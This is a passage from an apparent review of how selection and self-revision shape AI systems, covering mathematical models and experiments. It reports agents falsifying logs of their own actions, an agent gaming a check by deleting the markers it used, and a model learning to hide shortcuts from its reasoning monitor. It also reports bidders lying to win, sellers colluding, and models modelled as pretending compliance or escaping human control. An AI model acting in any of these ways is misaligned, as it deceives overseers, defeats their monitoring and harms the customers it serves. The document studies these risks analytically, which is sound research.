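Rana and Singh propose that regulators ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their risk assessment looks for five properties, which the cases above have to different degrees:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Air and colleagues' chain of copies | Hugging Face agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances | When a fixed program picks it | Yes, on instruction | No |
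| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes | Yes | Yes, through shared notes and files |
| Varies what it passes on | Yes | Not by design | Yes |
| Faces selection | Yes, by coding tests | Little, since the copies were identical | Only among shared habits |
| Has access to outside systems | Very limited | To test machines | Yes, without permission |

This list is sensible, but it doesn't yet include thresholds. Even an ordinary assistant with a memory, a web browser and users who might switch to a rival has several of these properties. Regulators would need to decide how much of each is too much and which combinations matter.

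Rana and Singh propose more definite conditions for release. Agents would not be allowed to obtain cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers would have to sign each variant so that they could revoke it later, and keep independent logs of risky actions. The Hugging Face attack supports requiring independent logs, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. But these rules would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

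Leading developers now give replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but Air and colleagues report that it dropped this threshold in 2026. OpenAI's tests of replication no longer determine whether it can release a model. These changes look premature, given how quickly success rates are rising.

If investigators found AI copies running on machines that nobody had assigned to them, four observations together would show that the copies were feral:

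- Each copy makes more than one working copy on average, over several generations, without anyone approving it.
- The copies differ in their weights, prompts, notes or tools, and each copy's descendants resemble it more than they resemble the rest of the population.
- Variants with the same feature spread repeatedly in separate places. A single rise could be luck, for example if one copy happened to find a poorly guarded data center. But a feature with no effect would be about as likely to become rarer as more common, so its chance of spreading in ten independent outbreaks would be only about 1 in 1,000.
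- No person writes the new features or chooses which variants to keep. Defenders who try to delete every copy don't count as choosing, just as doctors who prescribe antibiotics don't choose resistant bacteria.

The last observation would be the hardest to make, because a criminal could keep releasing improved versions of an AI worm, and from outside this would look much like evolution. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records of their systems' prompts, memories, tools and merged models. These records could help investigators trace where a population started, but they would not cover changes after it escaped.

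## What mathematical models of AI evolution predict

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, April 2023) that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80% without offering a mathematical model. Biologists and economists routinely build such models, and Cowen wanted one that included two simple ideas. The first is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs should evolve to please people, at least at first. The second is that people can use the kind of contract that economists recommend when an employee's effort is hard to observe. An AI that shirked completely would attract no more investment.

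The complaint was fair, because a verbal argument can show that selection pushes in some direction but rarely shows how fast a population will change or what would stop it. Models built since then support parts of both Hendrycks's case and Cowen's.

### How far a few generations can go

Yudkowsky had asked for numbers much earlier, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Perry Metzger had written that selection pressure exists wherever competitors for limited resources can pass on their characteristics, and Yudkowsky asked in reply how much pressure. By a standard estimate, a gene with an advantage of s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. For an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. A complex organ needs many such genes, some of which are useful only after others have spread. DNA can support this because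 cells copy it with only about one error per 100 million bases.

Companies compete and sometimes spin off new companies, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, partly because a chief executive can't be copied. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection can accumulate over only four generations. Bankruptcy still removes badly run companies, but people design most of the complicated features that companies have.

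Tiny self-copying machines could have nearly perfect heredity, but Yudkowsky thought they would run out of material before they evolved much. If the first machine weighed a trillionth of a milligram, its copies would outweigh the Earth after about 140 doublings. A reader replied that a dangerous change need not be complex. If each machine had a circuit that limited its copying, one mutation that broke the circuit could start runaway growth. This objection is good and applies to AI, because removing a safeguard takes much less evolution than building a new ability.

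AI also goes through few generations. If each cycle of training and release takes three months, 768 cycles take 192 years. But this limit applies to blind selection. Lo and Zhao calculated how much difference learning and design make. In each generation of their model, one of two actions succeeds, and individuals that take the other leave no offspring. A lineage does best by dividing its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. The environment then changes so that the action that succeeded 40% of the time now succeeds 60% of the time. Only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way.

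With selection alone, the population took about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth lost to the change. It took 22 when individuals could also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement, and 6.2 when they could also design and test one variant of themselves per generation. At three months per generation, these times are 36 years, five and a half years and about 18 months. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that elaborate selfish instincts will slowly evolve in AI, but it gives little reason to expect AI to change slowly. The two faster times depend on the assumption that learning always moves behavior in the right direction.

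### Fisher's theorem and programs that design programs

Fisher's theorem, published in 1930, seems to promise that evolution makes populations steadily fitter. Harris derives it by using fitness itself as the trait in the Price equation. If f is fitness and ⟨f⟩ is its average, then from one generation to the next:

change in ⟨f⟩ = Var(f)/⟨f⟩ + average change in fitness between parent and offspring

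Because variance can't be negative, average fitness rises until the fittest type in the original population has taken over, provided offspring are exact copies of their parents. Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises to 2.5 in one generation. But if every offspring has 30% lower fitness than its parent, the average falls to 1.75 despite selection.

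In biology, mutations usually change fitness only a little. An AI that designs its successor could change almost everything in one step, so the effect of redesign could easily outweigh the effect of selection, for better or worse. Harris therefore replaces the biologist's fixed set of types with an endlessly branching tree of programs. The number of programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage would almost never return to an earlier design. Each program has some probability of designing each possible successor. People control fitness, by deciding how much computing power to give each program's descendants, but they can't set these probabilities.

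Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. If every program designs only one successor, and each successor is worse than its parent, fitness can fall to zero because there is nothing better to select.

A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent:

g = lim (⟨f₀⟩ × ⟨f₁⟩ × … × ⟨fₜ₋₁⟩)^(1/t) as t grows

Here ⟨fₛ⟩ is the average fitness of the program's descendants after s generations, so g is the lineage's average growth factor per generation. Suppose program A has fitness 5 but all its descendants have fitness 1.1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. A's lineage is five times as large after one generation, but B's is larger after seven and eventually dominates the population. This is a practical problem for developers, because testing an AI system reveals much more about its own abilities than about the systems it will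 design.

### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest level that any program in the tree can reach or approach, under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. He calls the second condition η-locking. Even if every redesigned successor is worse, the locked copies keep their ancestor's fitness and continue to multiply.

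A weaker condition, that every program has a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, is not enough. If η is 10% and the maximum fitness is 2, it guarantees only that the long-run average growth factor is at least 0.2, because a lineage might lose 90% of its best designs in every generation.

Convergence can also be slow. If locked copies with fitness 2 start as one in a million in a population whose other members have fitness 1.8, they need 132 generations to become the majority. Developers already do something like locking when they keep an old model's weights and return to them if its successor disappoints. But in Harris's model a program's fitness never changes. People's needs do change, so an exact copy of a language model from 2020 would attract few users today.

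High average fitness also does not guarantee safety, because a few dangerous programs could be running among millions of good ones. Harris shows that expected benefit to people converges along with fitness only if the harm any one program can do has a limit.

### When deception adds to fitness

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness has two parts, one earned by real capability and the other by deceiving the people who evaluate it:

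f = f_C + f_D

He assumes that the two parts evolve independently, so a lineage can combine the best reachable capability with the most successful reachable deception. Under η-locking and limited fitness, total fitness converges to its maximum. Total fitness is the sum of the two parts, so it can reach its maximum only if both parts do. Selection therefore produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

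If capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception can add up to 1, the best deceptive program has fitness 11 and the best honest one has 10. If they start in equal numbers, the deceptive program's copies outnumber the honest one's by 117 to 1 after 50 generations. If better evaluators cut deception's maximum contribution to 0.1, reaching that ratio would take about 480 generations, but selection would still favor deception. Selection would favor honesty only if deception lowered fitness overall, for example because people deleted the lineages they caught deceiving them.

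This is a good reply to the first of Cowen's two ideas, since an AI can please people by fooling them. But it depends on the assumption of independence. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, no program could reach both maximums, and selection might lead to much less deception.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) reports a related problem that can arise without any program misleading its evaluators on purpose. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had a test score and a true value to the world. Eicher calls a harmful belief that scores well "deceptive". When scores and true values were unrelated, selection on scores raised the share of deceptive beliefs from about 25% to 35%. Even when their correlation was 0.8, some deceptive beliefs could spread through the whole population. The simulations produced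 significantly less deception only when evaluators improved, the tests changed and new beliefs kept appearing.

Harris suggests using automated tests instead of human judgment to allocate computing power, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Lo and Zhao give the example of an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the markers the check relied on.

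Results in the real world could eventually correct a bad test, because lineages that do well in practice would outgrow those that only score well. But this works slowly when the test is nearly right. In Lo and Zhao's two-action model, suppose the best division is 60–40 and the test rewards 55–45. The lineage with the better behavior grows faster by only

0.6 ln(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.005

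or about 0.5% per generation. If it starts as one individual in 10,000, it needs about 1,800 generations to catch up.

### Helping people as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), also by Lo and Zhao, examines when natural selection would support Butler's idea that machines will treat people well because they need them. In its model, AIs can supply the resources for their own copying in ordinary times but may need people after a disaster.

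AIs that need people won't necessarily evolve to help them. If some AIs help people, and people then become richer and support all AIs equally, helpfulness becomes rarer, because helping puts the helpful AIs at a disadvantage while their rivals get the same benefit. Yudkowsky made the same point in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* with an imaginary "Frodo gene", which saves its whole species from extinction but doesn't become more common, because it helps carriers and non-carriers alike.

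Helpfulness can spread if people favor the AIs that helped them. Copies of the same model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them. In Lo and Zhao's model, such a failure happens with probability p in each AI generation. In generations without one, each copy either puts all its resources into making more copies or diverts a fraction c to helping people. After a failure, people restore a copy with probability s if it helped and 1 − s if it didn't.

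The long-run growth of a lineage depends on f, the share of its copies that help. In the simplest case, people never make mistakes (s = 1) and the lineage can't restore itself. Apart from a constant, its growth rate is then

p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

This is highest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which gives f = p/c. If failures happen in 2% of generations (p = 0.02) and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources (c = 0.1), selection favors lineages in which 20% of copies help (f = 0.2).

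A lineage that never helps people grows fastest until the first failure, when it dies out. A lineage in which every copy helps survives the failure intact but grows 10% less in every ordinary generation. Over 50 generations with one failure, a lineage in which 20% of copies help ends up about 13 times as large as the fully helpful one, even though it loses four-fifths of its copies in the failure. Selection therefore favors lineages in which a limited share of copies help.

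People's mistakes and AI's ability to restore itself both reduce this amount. Let h be the lineage's capacity to restore itself as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. For s above one half:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

If the formula gives a negative number, no copies help. With p at 2% and c at 10%, it gives these results:

| Accuracy of people's restoration (s) | AI's capacity to restore itself (h) | Share of copies that help (f) |
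|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 21% | 0 |

Helpfulness disappears if people's accuracy falls below about 85.5%, even when AI depends on them completely. It also disappears once AI can do about a fifth as much restoration as people can, even when people make no mistakes.

These figures assume that a lineage's copies act independently. If all copies act alike in each generation, the lineage can't partly insure itself by mixing behaviors, and selection favors either complete helpfulness or none. With the same p and c, and with perfectly accurate people, the limit on h then falls from about 20% to 0.6%. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so the true limit may be closer to 0.6%.

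Selection can also undermine the arrangement. If self-repair protects a lineage more per unit of resources than helping people does, selection shifts all the resources to self-repair. Even without better technology, a growing AI population divides a fixed amount of human help among more copies, which makes each copy's own capacity relatively more important. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and others share the benefit. The temptation to leave the checking to others is real, but Lo and Zhao model it as selection between two inherited types of human, which seems unrealistic. Governments, for example, can pay for inspectors out of taxes.

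### Enough help for people to survive

Selection can preserve some helpfulness without preserving enough. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

where γ is its growth rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit from helpful activity, β₋ is the harm from other AI activity, and Λ is AI's influence, which increases with the number of AIs per person. If that influence can grow without limit, people eventually decline unless f exceeds β₋/(β₊ + β₋).

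If helpful activity does nine times as much good as other activity does harm, people need f to be above 10%. In the numerical case above, with almost no self-repair, this requires an accuracy of about 91.5%. If accuracy is between 85.5% and 91.5%, selection keeps some AIs helpful, but the human population still shrinks towards zero. If helpful activity does only three times as much good, people need f to be above 25%, which selection wouldn't sustain even with perfect accuracy.

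In this model, people die out only if AI can keep growing without them. When failures are rare, AI needs very little independence to do this. Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations, each copy becomes 1.5 copies in an ordinary generation, and only one copy in a million survives a failure without human help. Average growth is still positive, at 0.98 ln 1.5 + 0.02 ln 0.000001, or about 0.12 per generation. But if no copies can survive a failure without human help, AI can't drive people to extinction. As people decline, they restore fewer AIs, so the AI population collapses over the next few failures and people recover.

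Luck can decide the outcome when people's capacity to restore AI grows with their numbers. In 52% of 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, human population growth made AI helpful enough within ten human generations. Early failures could help people by slowing AI's growth while the human population increased.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of their parameters, and selection favored enough helpfulness in only 2.4% of them. They warn that this isn't a probability, since nobody has measured the parameters. The result depends heavily on the assumption that people reward AI only after failures. When the AIs that people chose to reward also received an extra 20% of ordinary resources, the figure rose to 36%.

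Cowen's objection is strongest on this point, because customers pay for useful AI every day. If B is the size of the everyday reward, selection favors complete helpfulness whenever

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

If people are 90% accurate and the cost is 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness. This result is encouraging, but customers reward what helps them, which isn't always what helps people in general.

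### Penalties that select for pretending

People might punish unhelpful AIs as well as reward helpful ones. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that removes a fraction π of the copies of any AI that people judge to be self-directed, meaning that it serves only its own replication. People misjudge an AI with probability ε. A self-directed AI's growth factor is then 1 − (1 − ε)π times that of an AI that faces no penalty and helps nobody, and a compliant AI's is (1 − c)(1 − επ) times that baseline. An AI can also use resources to look compliant, or to copy itself through channels that people don't control, and so avoid the penalty entirely.

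In their example, complying costs 10%, pretending costs 15%, escaping costs 20%, and people misjudge one AI in ten:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favors real compliance only if the penalty for self-direction is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is weaker, self-directed AIs lose too little to be selected against. If it is stronger, compliant AIs lose so much when people misjudge them that AIs that spend resources on looking compliant do better. Lo and Zhao cite a similar effect in training, where researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior that showed in their written reasoning, and strong pressure taught the models to hide it.

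This doesn't mean that people should be lenient. If they misjudged only one AI in 20, no penalty would be too strong, because compliant AIs would rarely be penalized. Making it harder for AIs to pretend to comply would also help.

### Who controls reproduction

In Harris's model, people allocate all the computing, so the AIs are domesticated, although they design their own successors. Lo and Zhao mostly consider largely feral AIs, which copy themselves and depend on people only for repairs or extra resources. People directly control copying only in the part of the paper about penalties.

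Harris's theorems about lineage exponents and η-locking don't depend on human control, because they apply to any source of fitness as long as a program's fitness stays the same. But if AIs obtained their own computing power, fitness would measure how well they did so, and convergence to maximum fitness would be alarming. His result about deception does depend on human control, because fooling an evaluator doesn't increase a program's fitness once evaluators have no influence over copying. His remedy also depends on human control, because someone has to enforce the results of the automated tests.

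Lo and Zhao's insurance result requires people to have partial control. If people controlled all copying and judged AIs accurately, they could refuse to copy unhelpful ones without waiting for a failure. If AIs could do all their own repairs, they would have no reason to buy insurance. The forecast of human extinction applies only if AIs can grow without people, while the warning about strong penalties applies only while people still control most copying.

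Current AI is much closer to Harris's assumption, since people still decide which models to train and run. Lo and Zhao also ask what would happen to helpful AIs if that control ended. If helping lowered an AI's fitness by 5% and people no longer favored helpful AIs, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to self-directed ones would fall by about 92% in 50 AI generations. The decline can be much slower if people still favor helpful AIs to some extent. In three such simulated cases, the share of helpful behavior averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations, although in one case it was heading for 20%, less than people needed to survive. The share typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to approach its final level, so people could easily mistake the early decline for stability.

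Harris assumes that people keep control of AI, and Lo and Zhao choose the date when that control ends, so neither model predicts whether people will lose it.

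## What experiments on selection among AI agents found

Harris's model predicts that selection will favor deception wherever it gives agents an advantage, but researchers have to test whether it does in a given market. Several groups have tried, by putting language models into small simulated markets and games and recording how the models' behavior changes. People write the rules in all of these experiments, so the agents are domesticated, and the main question is which traits the rules end up rewarding.

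Papers in this area tend to call it "evolution" when a program copies some agents more than others, when training changes a model's weights, or when an agent rewrites its own instructions after seeing how it did. In the Price equation's terms, only the first is selection, and the other two are transmission.

### A simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of population selection. In each run, 20 agents answered one arithmetic question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), per round for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

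Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors as a parent. Claude then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation" to make a new agent.

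Nobody told the agents what the market charged for or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. Claude didn't know the rules either when it rewrote the prompts, so no agent could have schemed to win.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no money. In each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others chosen at random. This keeps variation and heredity, but an agent's traits no longer affect its chance of being copied, so the condition shows what the rewriting does by itself. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

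| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Largest lineage's share of final agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

When errors are fined, an agent that is right 37% of the time loses an average of 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds, while one that is right more than 80% of the time makes a profit. In the token market, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units a round no matter how good its answers are. The average agent there was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so selection probably hadn't finished.

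Where errors were fined, the surviving prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, one surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory".

### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was a trait correlated with token use, even though the market never rewarded wrong answers. Claude multiplies large numbers much better when it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, so token use accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so it came from the model and not from selection.

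Pilgrim and colleagues chose this pair of traits because researchers already knew the two were linked. A company that cuts its AI costs may not know what else it is selecting for, just as dairy farmers found out about the drop in their cows' fertility only after it had happened.

A market can also charge for both traits. The experiment didn't include this, but its results give a rough idea of how large the fine for an error would need to be. Of the average agents from the end of the two markets, the careful one writes 283 more tokens than the silent calculator and is right 84 percentage points more often, so it earns more if the fine is above about 337 units (283/0.84). The fine of 500 would be enough if customers caught every error. If they caught fewer than about two-thirds of errors, the silent calculator would still earn more.

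The result is therefore less alarming for arithmetic, which anyone can check, than for legal advice or medical summaries. Pilgrim and colleagues similarly note that people often can't verify an AI system's work or don't bother to. They compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish AIs that Hendrycks describes. The comparison fits the biological sense of "selfish", since these agents stayed in the market by taking money for wrong answers. But Boudry could point out that whoever wrote the market's rules could have prevented this.

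### How much of the change was selection

In the neutral condition, which had no market, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise wasn't statistically significant, but Claude may tend to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them. The rise was about half as large as the one in the market that fined errors, so selection may not explain all of the improvement in that market.

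Accuracy ended significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, so selection did contribute. The rewriting bias probably explains less than half of the improvement, since the neutral populations replaced two agents a round and the market that fined errors replaced only 0.74. Token use didn't differ significantly between those two conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that fines for errors select for longer answers. In the token market, selection worked against any rewriting bias in token use and easily outweighed it.

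Selection also worked quickly. In the market that fined errors, accuracy rose by 57 points even though the market replaced only about 19 agents in a whole run, fewer than the 20 it started with. Much of this gain must have come from selecting among the initial prompts. Yudkowsky's estimate of hundreds of generations applies to a rare gene in a large population, while these populations were small and started with plenty of useful variation.

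The experiment was limited to one model and one kind of task, the agents never interacted, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some settings in a pilot. They present the experiment as an example of AI evolution under one set of sufficient conditions, and it is a convincing one, but it can't show how often real markets meet such conditions.

### Training models to please an audience

Competition can also change AI through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a title borrowed from Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. For each task, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. One training method used only the winning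 message, and another also taught the model to predict the readers' comments.

The trained models generally won more votes than the originals, and in nine of ten comparisons they also misbehaved more. Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one post about a bombing, a trained model raised the death toll from the reported 78 to 80. In a sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description hadn't mentioned the material.

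Some of the headline figures sound worse than they are. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by as much as 57%, but that was an increase from 0.91% to 1.43% of Qwen's pitches, or about five more in every thousand. That version of Qwen also won almost no extra sales. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%. Dishonesty fell in only one comparison, in which Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation dropped from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%.

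Pleasing an audience doesn't always require lying to it, though approval and lying rose together in most of these tests. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning itself. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have served the same purpose as Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition.

El and Zou also tested whether real people shared the simulated readers' preferences. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's 56.2% of the time. This supports the claim that training made the pitches more persuasive, but doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people. El and Zou call the bad behavior emergent misalignment, using the term more loosely than Betley and colleagues did, because the behavior appeared in the same tasks the model was trained on.

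### Agents that revise their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two agents bid for a client's job. Each agent knows its true abilities, costs and deadlines. The client sees only what the agents say, and an auditor that sees everything counts their false claims. After one session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its instructions. The program doesn't remove or copy any agents, so all the change comes from self-revision.

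The agents rarely won at first. A single revision, with no guidance about honesty, raised GPT-5's win rate from 6% to 48% and the share of its turns that contained deception from 64% to 78%. The other five models changed in the same direction. The agents often explicitly chose deception in their private notes, which means many of their false claims weren't simple mistakes. In the simulated market, by contrast, agents changed without knowing what worked.

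Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", biologists' term for a behavior that rare alternatives can't displace once nearly everyone in a population has adopted it. One revision by one agent can't test whether deception is stable in this sense. Deception also didn't emerge from honesty, since the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision, with no mention of deception in their instructions.

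When the researchers steered the revision toward honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract and deceived in only about 40% of its turns. But the study counted more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after an unguided revision. In nine new scenarios, Qwen3-Max won 67% of the time with instructions revised toward honesty and every time with instructions revised toward deception. Agents that hadn't revised their instructions won at most 22% of the time. Better bidding accounted for much of the improvement, and deception seems to have added to it.

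The arena also left out the usual penalty for lying, since the client never learned whether the winner could do the job and bidders had no reputation to lose. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the setup may not capture the effects of reputation over time. Their result is good evidence about one-off deals with customers who can't check bidders' claims, but much weaker evidence about repeated business.

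In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an outside program repeatedly improved a set of instructions shared by two competing AI sellers. The sellers couldn't talk to each other, but they learned to cooperate at their customers' expense, keeping prices high by responding to each other's prices.

### When cooperation spreads

An older experiment gave agents reputations. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which one agent could give up some of its resources so that its partner received twice that amount. Partners never met again, but donors could see how generous a partner had recently been to others. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

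Under the same rule, generosity grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but declined in all five with GPT-4o agents. Small differences at the start seem to have mattered a great deal. First-generation Claude agents gave away at least 50% of their resources on average in the three runs where generosity grew, and 44% and 47% in the two where it didn't.

This experiment combined population selection with deliberate revision, whose effects are hard to separate. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents less so. Vallinder and Hughes say they can't rule out a bias of this kind as the cause, and Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral condition to deal with the same problem. All three models are now obsolete, so the result is mainly useful for showing that the outcome depends on the population as well as the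 selection rule.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied selection by the people who choose the agents, which may be where selection matters most in practice. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant instructed to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy the model and attitude of others whose assistants earned more. In larger groups, the selfish assistants took over and everyone ended up poorly off.

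One of the games shows why group size matters. Each agent can keep one unit or contribute it to a common fund, which doubles all contributions and divides them equally. If everyone contributes, each gets two units, and if nobody does, each keeps one. A contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. In the larger group, an agent therefore loses nearly all of what it contributes, which is the same problem the fish farmers had in Alexander's example.

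Willis and colleagues wrote selfishness into half of the instructions, so it didn't evolve from nothing. But the experiment illustrates a weakness in the comparison with dogs, because the result was bad for every user even though each kept full control of an obedient assistant and chose sensibly.

### Penalizing what a model writes

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or scoring well without doing the task properly, accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. Training was therefore penalizing evidence of bad behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

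During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's answers rose by 26%, while the use of words associated with shortcuts in its written reasoning fell by 61%. Someone who judged the model by that reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

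In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The change came from training and involved no population of competing agents, but it supports Müller and colleagues' warning about judging AI by outward behavior.

### The missing drive for dominance

None of these experiments found agents that sought power for its own sake. The silent calculators took over their market with no awareness of it. The bidders lied to win contracts because their instructions gave them that goal, and Google's model took shortcuts to get a better score. These results fit Ramsey and Tao's view that evolving AI can do harm without being selfish, and Hendrycks's argument, which does not require AI to have motives.

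This offers little reassurance, because most of the agents had no way to seize power. The experiments were also short, and their designers were studying other things.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, came closer to testing for drives. Their agents lived on a grid, used up energy as they moved, and died when it ran out. The agents were told what actions they could take, including sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy, but were not told to survive. In one test, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no food, and GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3% of trials. In another, agents were instructed to go after a treasure. GPT-4o did so every time when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed lethal poison.

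This is evidence against the claim that language models have nothing resembling an urge to survive. But the behavior varied a great deal between models and with the wording of the instructions. Neither Claude model ever attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% when the instructions described the situation as a game. The percentages are all consistent with only six trials per model, so the exact figures mean little.

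These tests involved no selection for survival. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behavior to pretraining, so it may be the kind of imitation that Heylighen's account of drives underestimates. If so, selection among agents could make this existing behavior more or less common. To find out which, researchers could combine this experiment with the simulated market, letting agents take resources from one another and copying those that earned the most. They would need the neutral condition, because rewriting the agents' prompts might by itself make them more aggressive.
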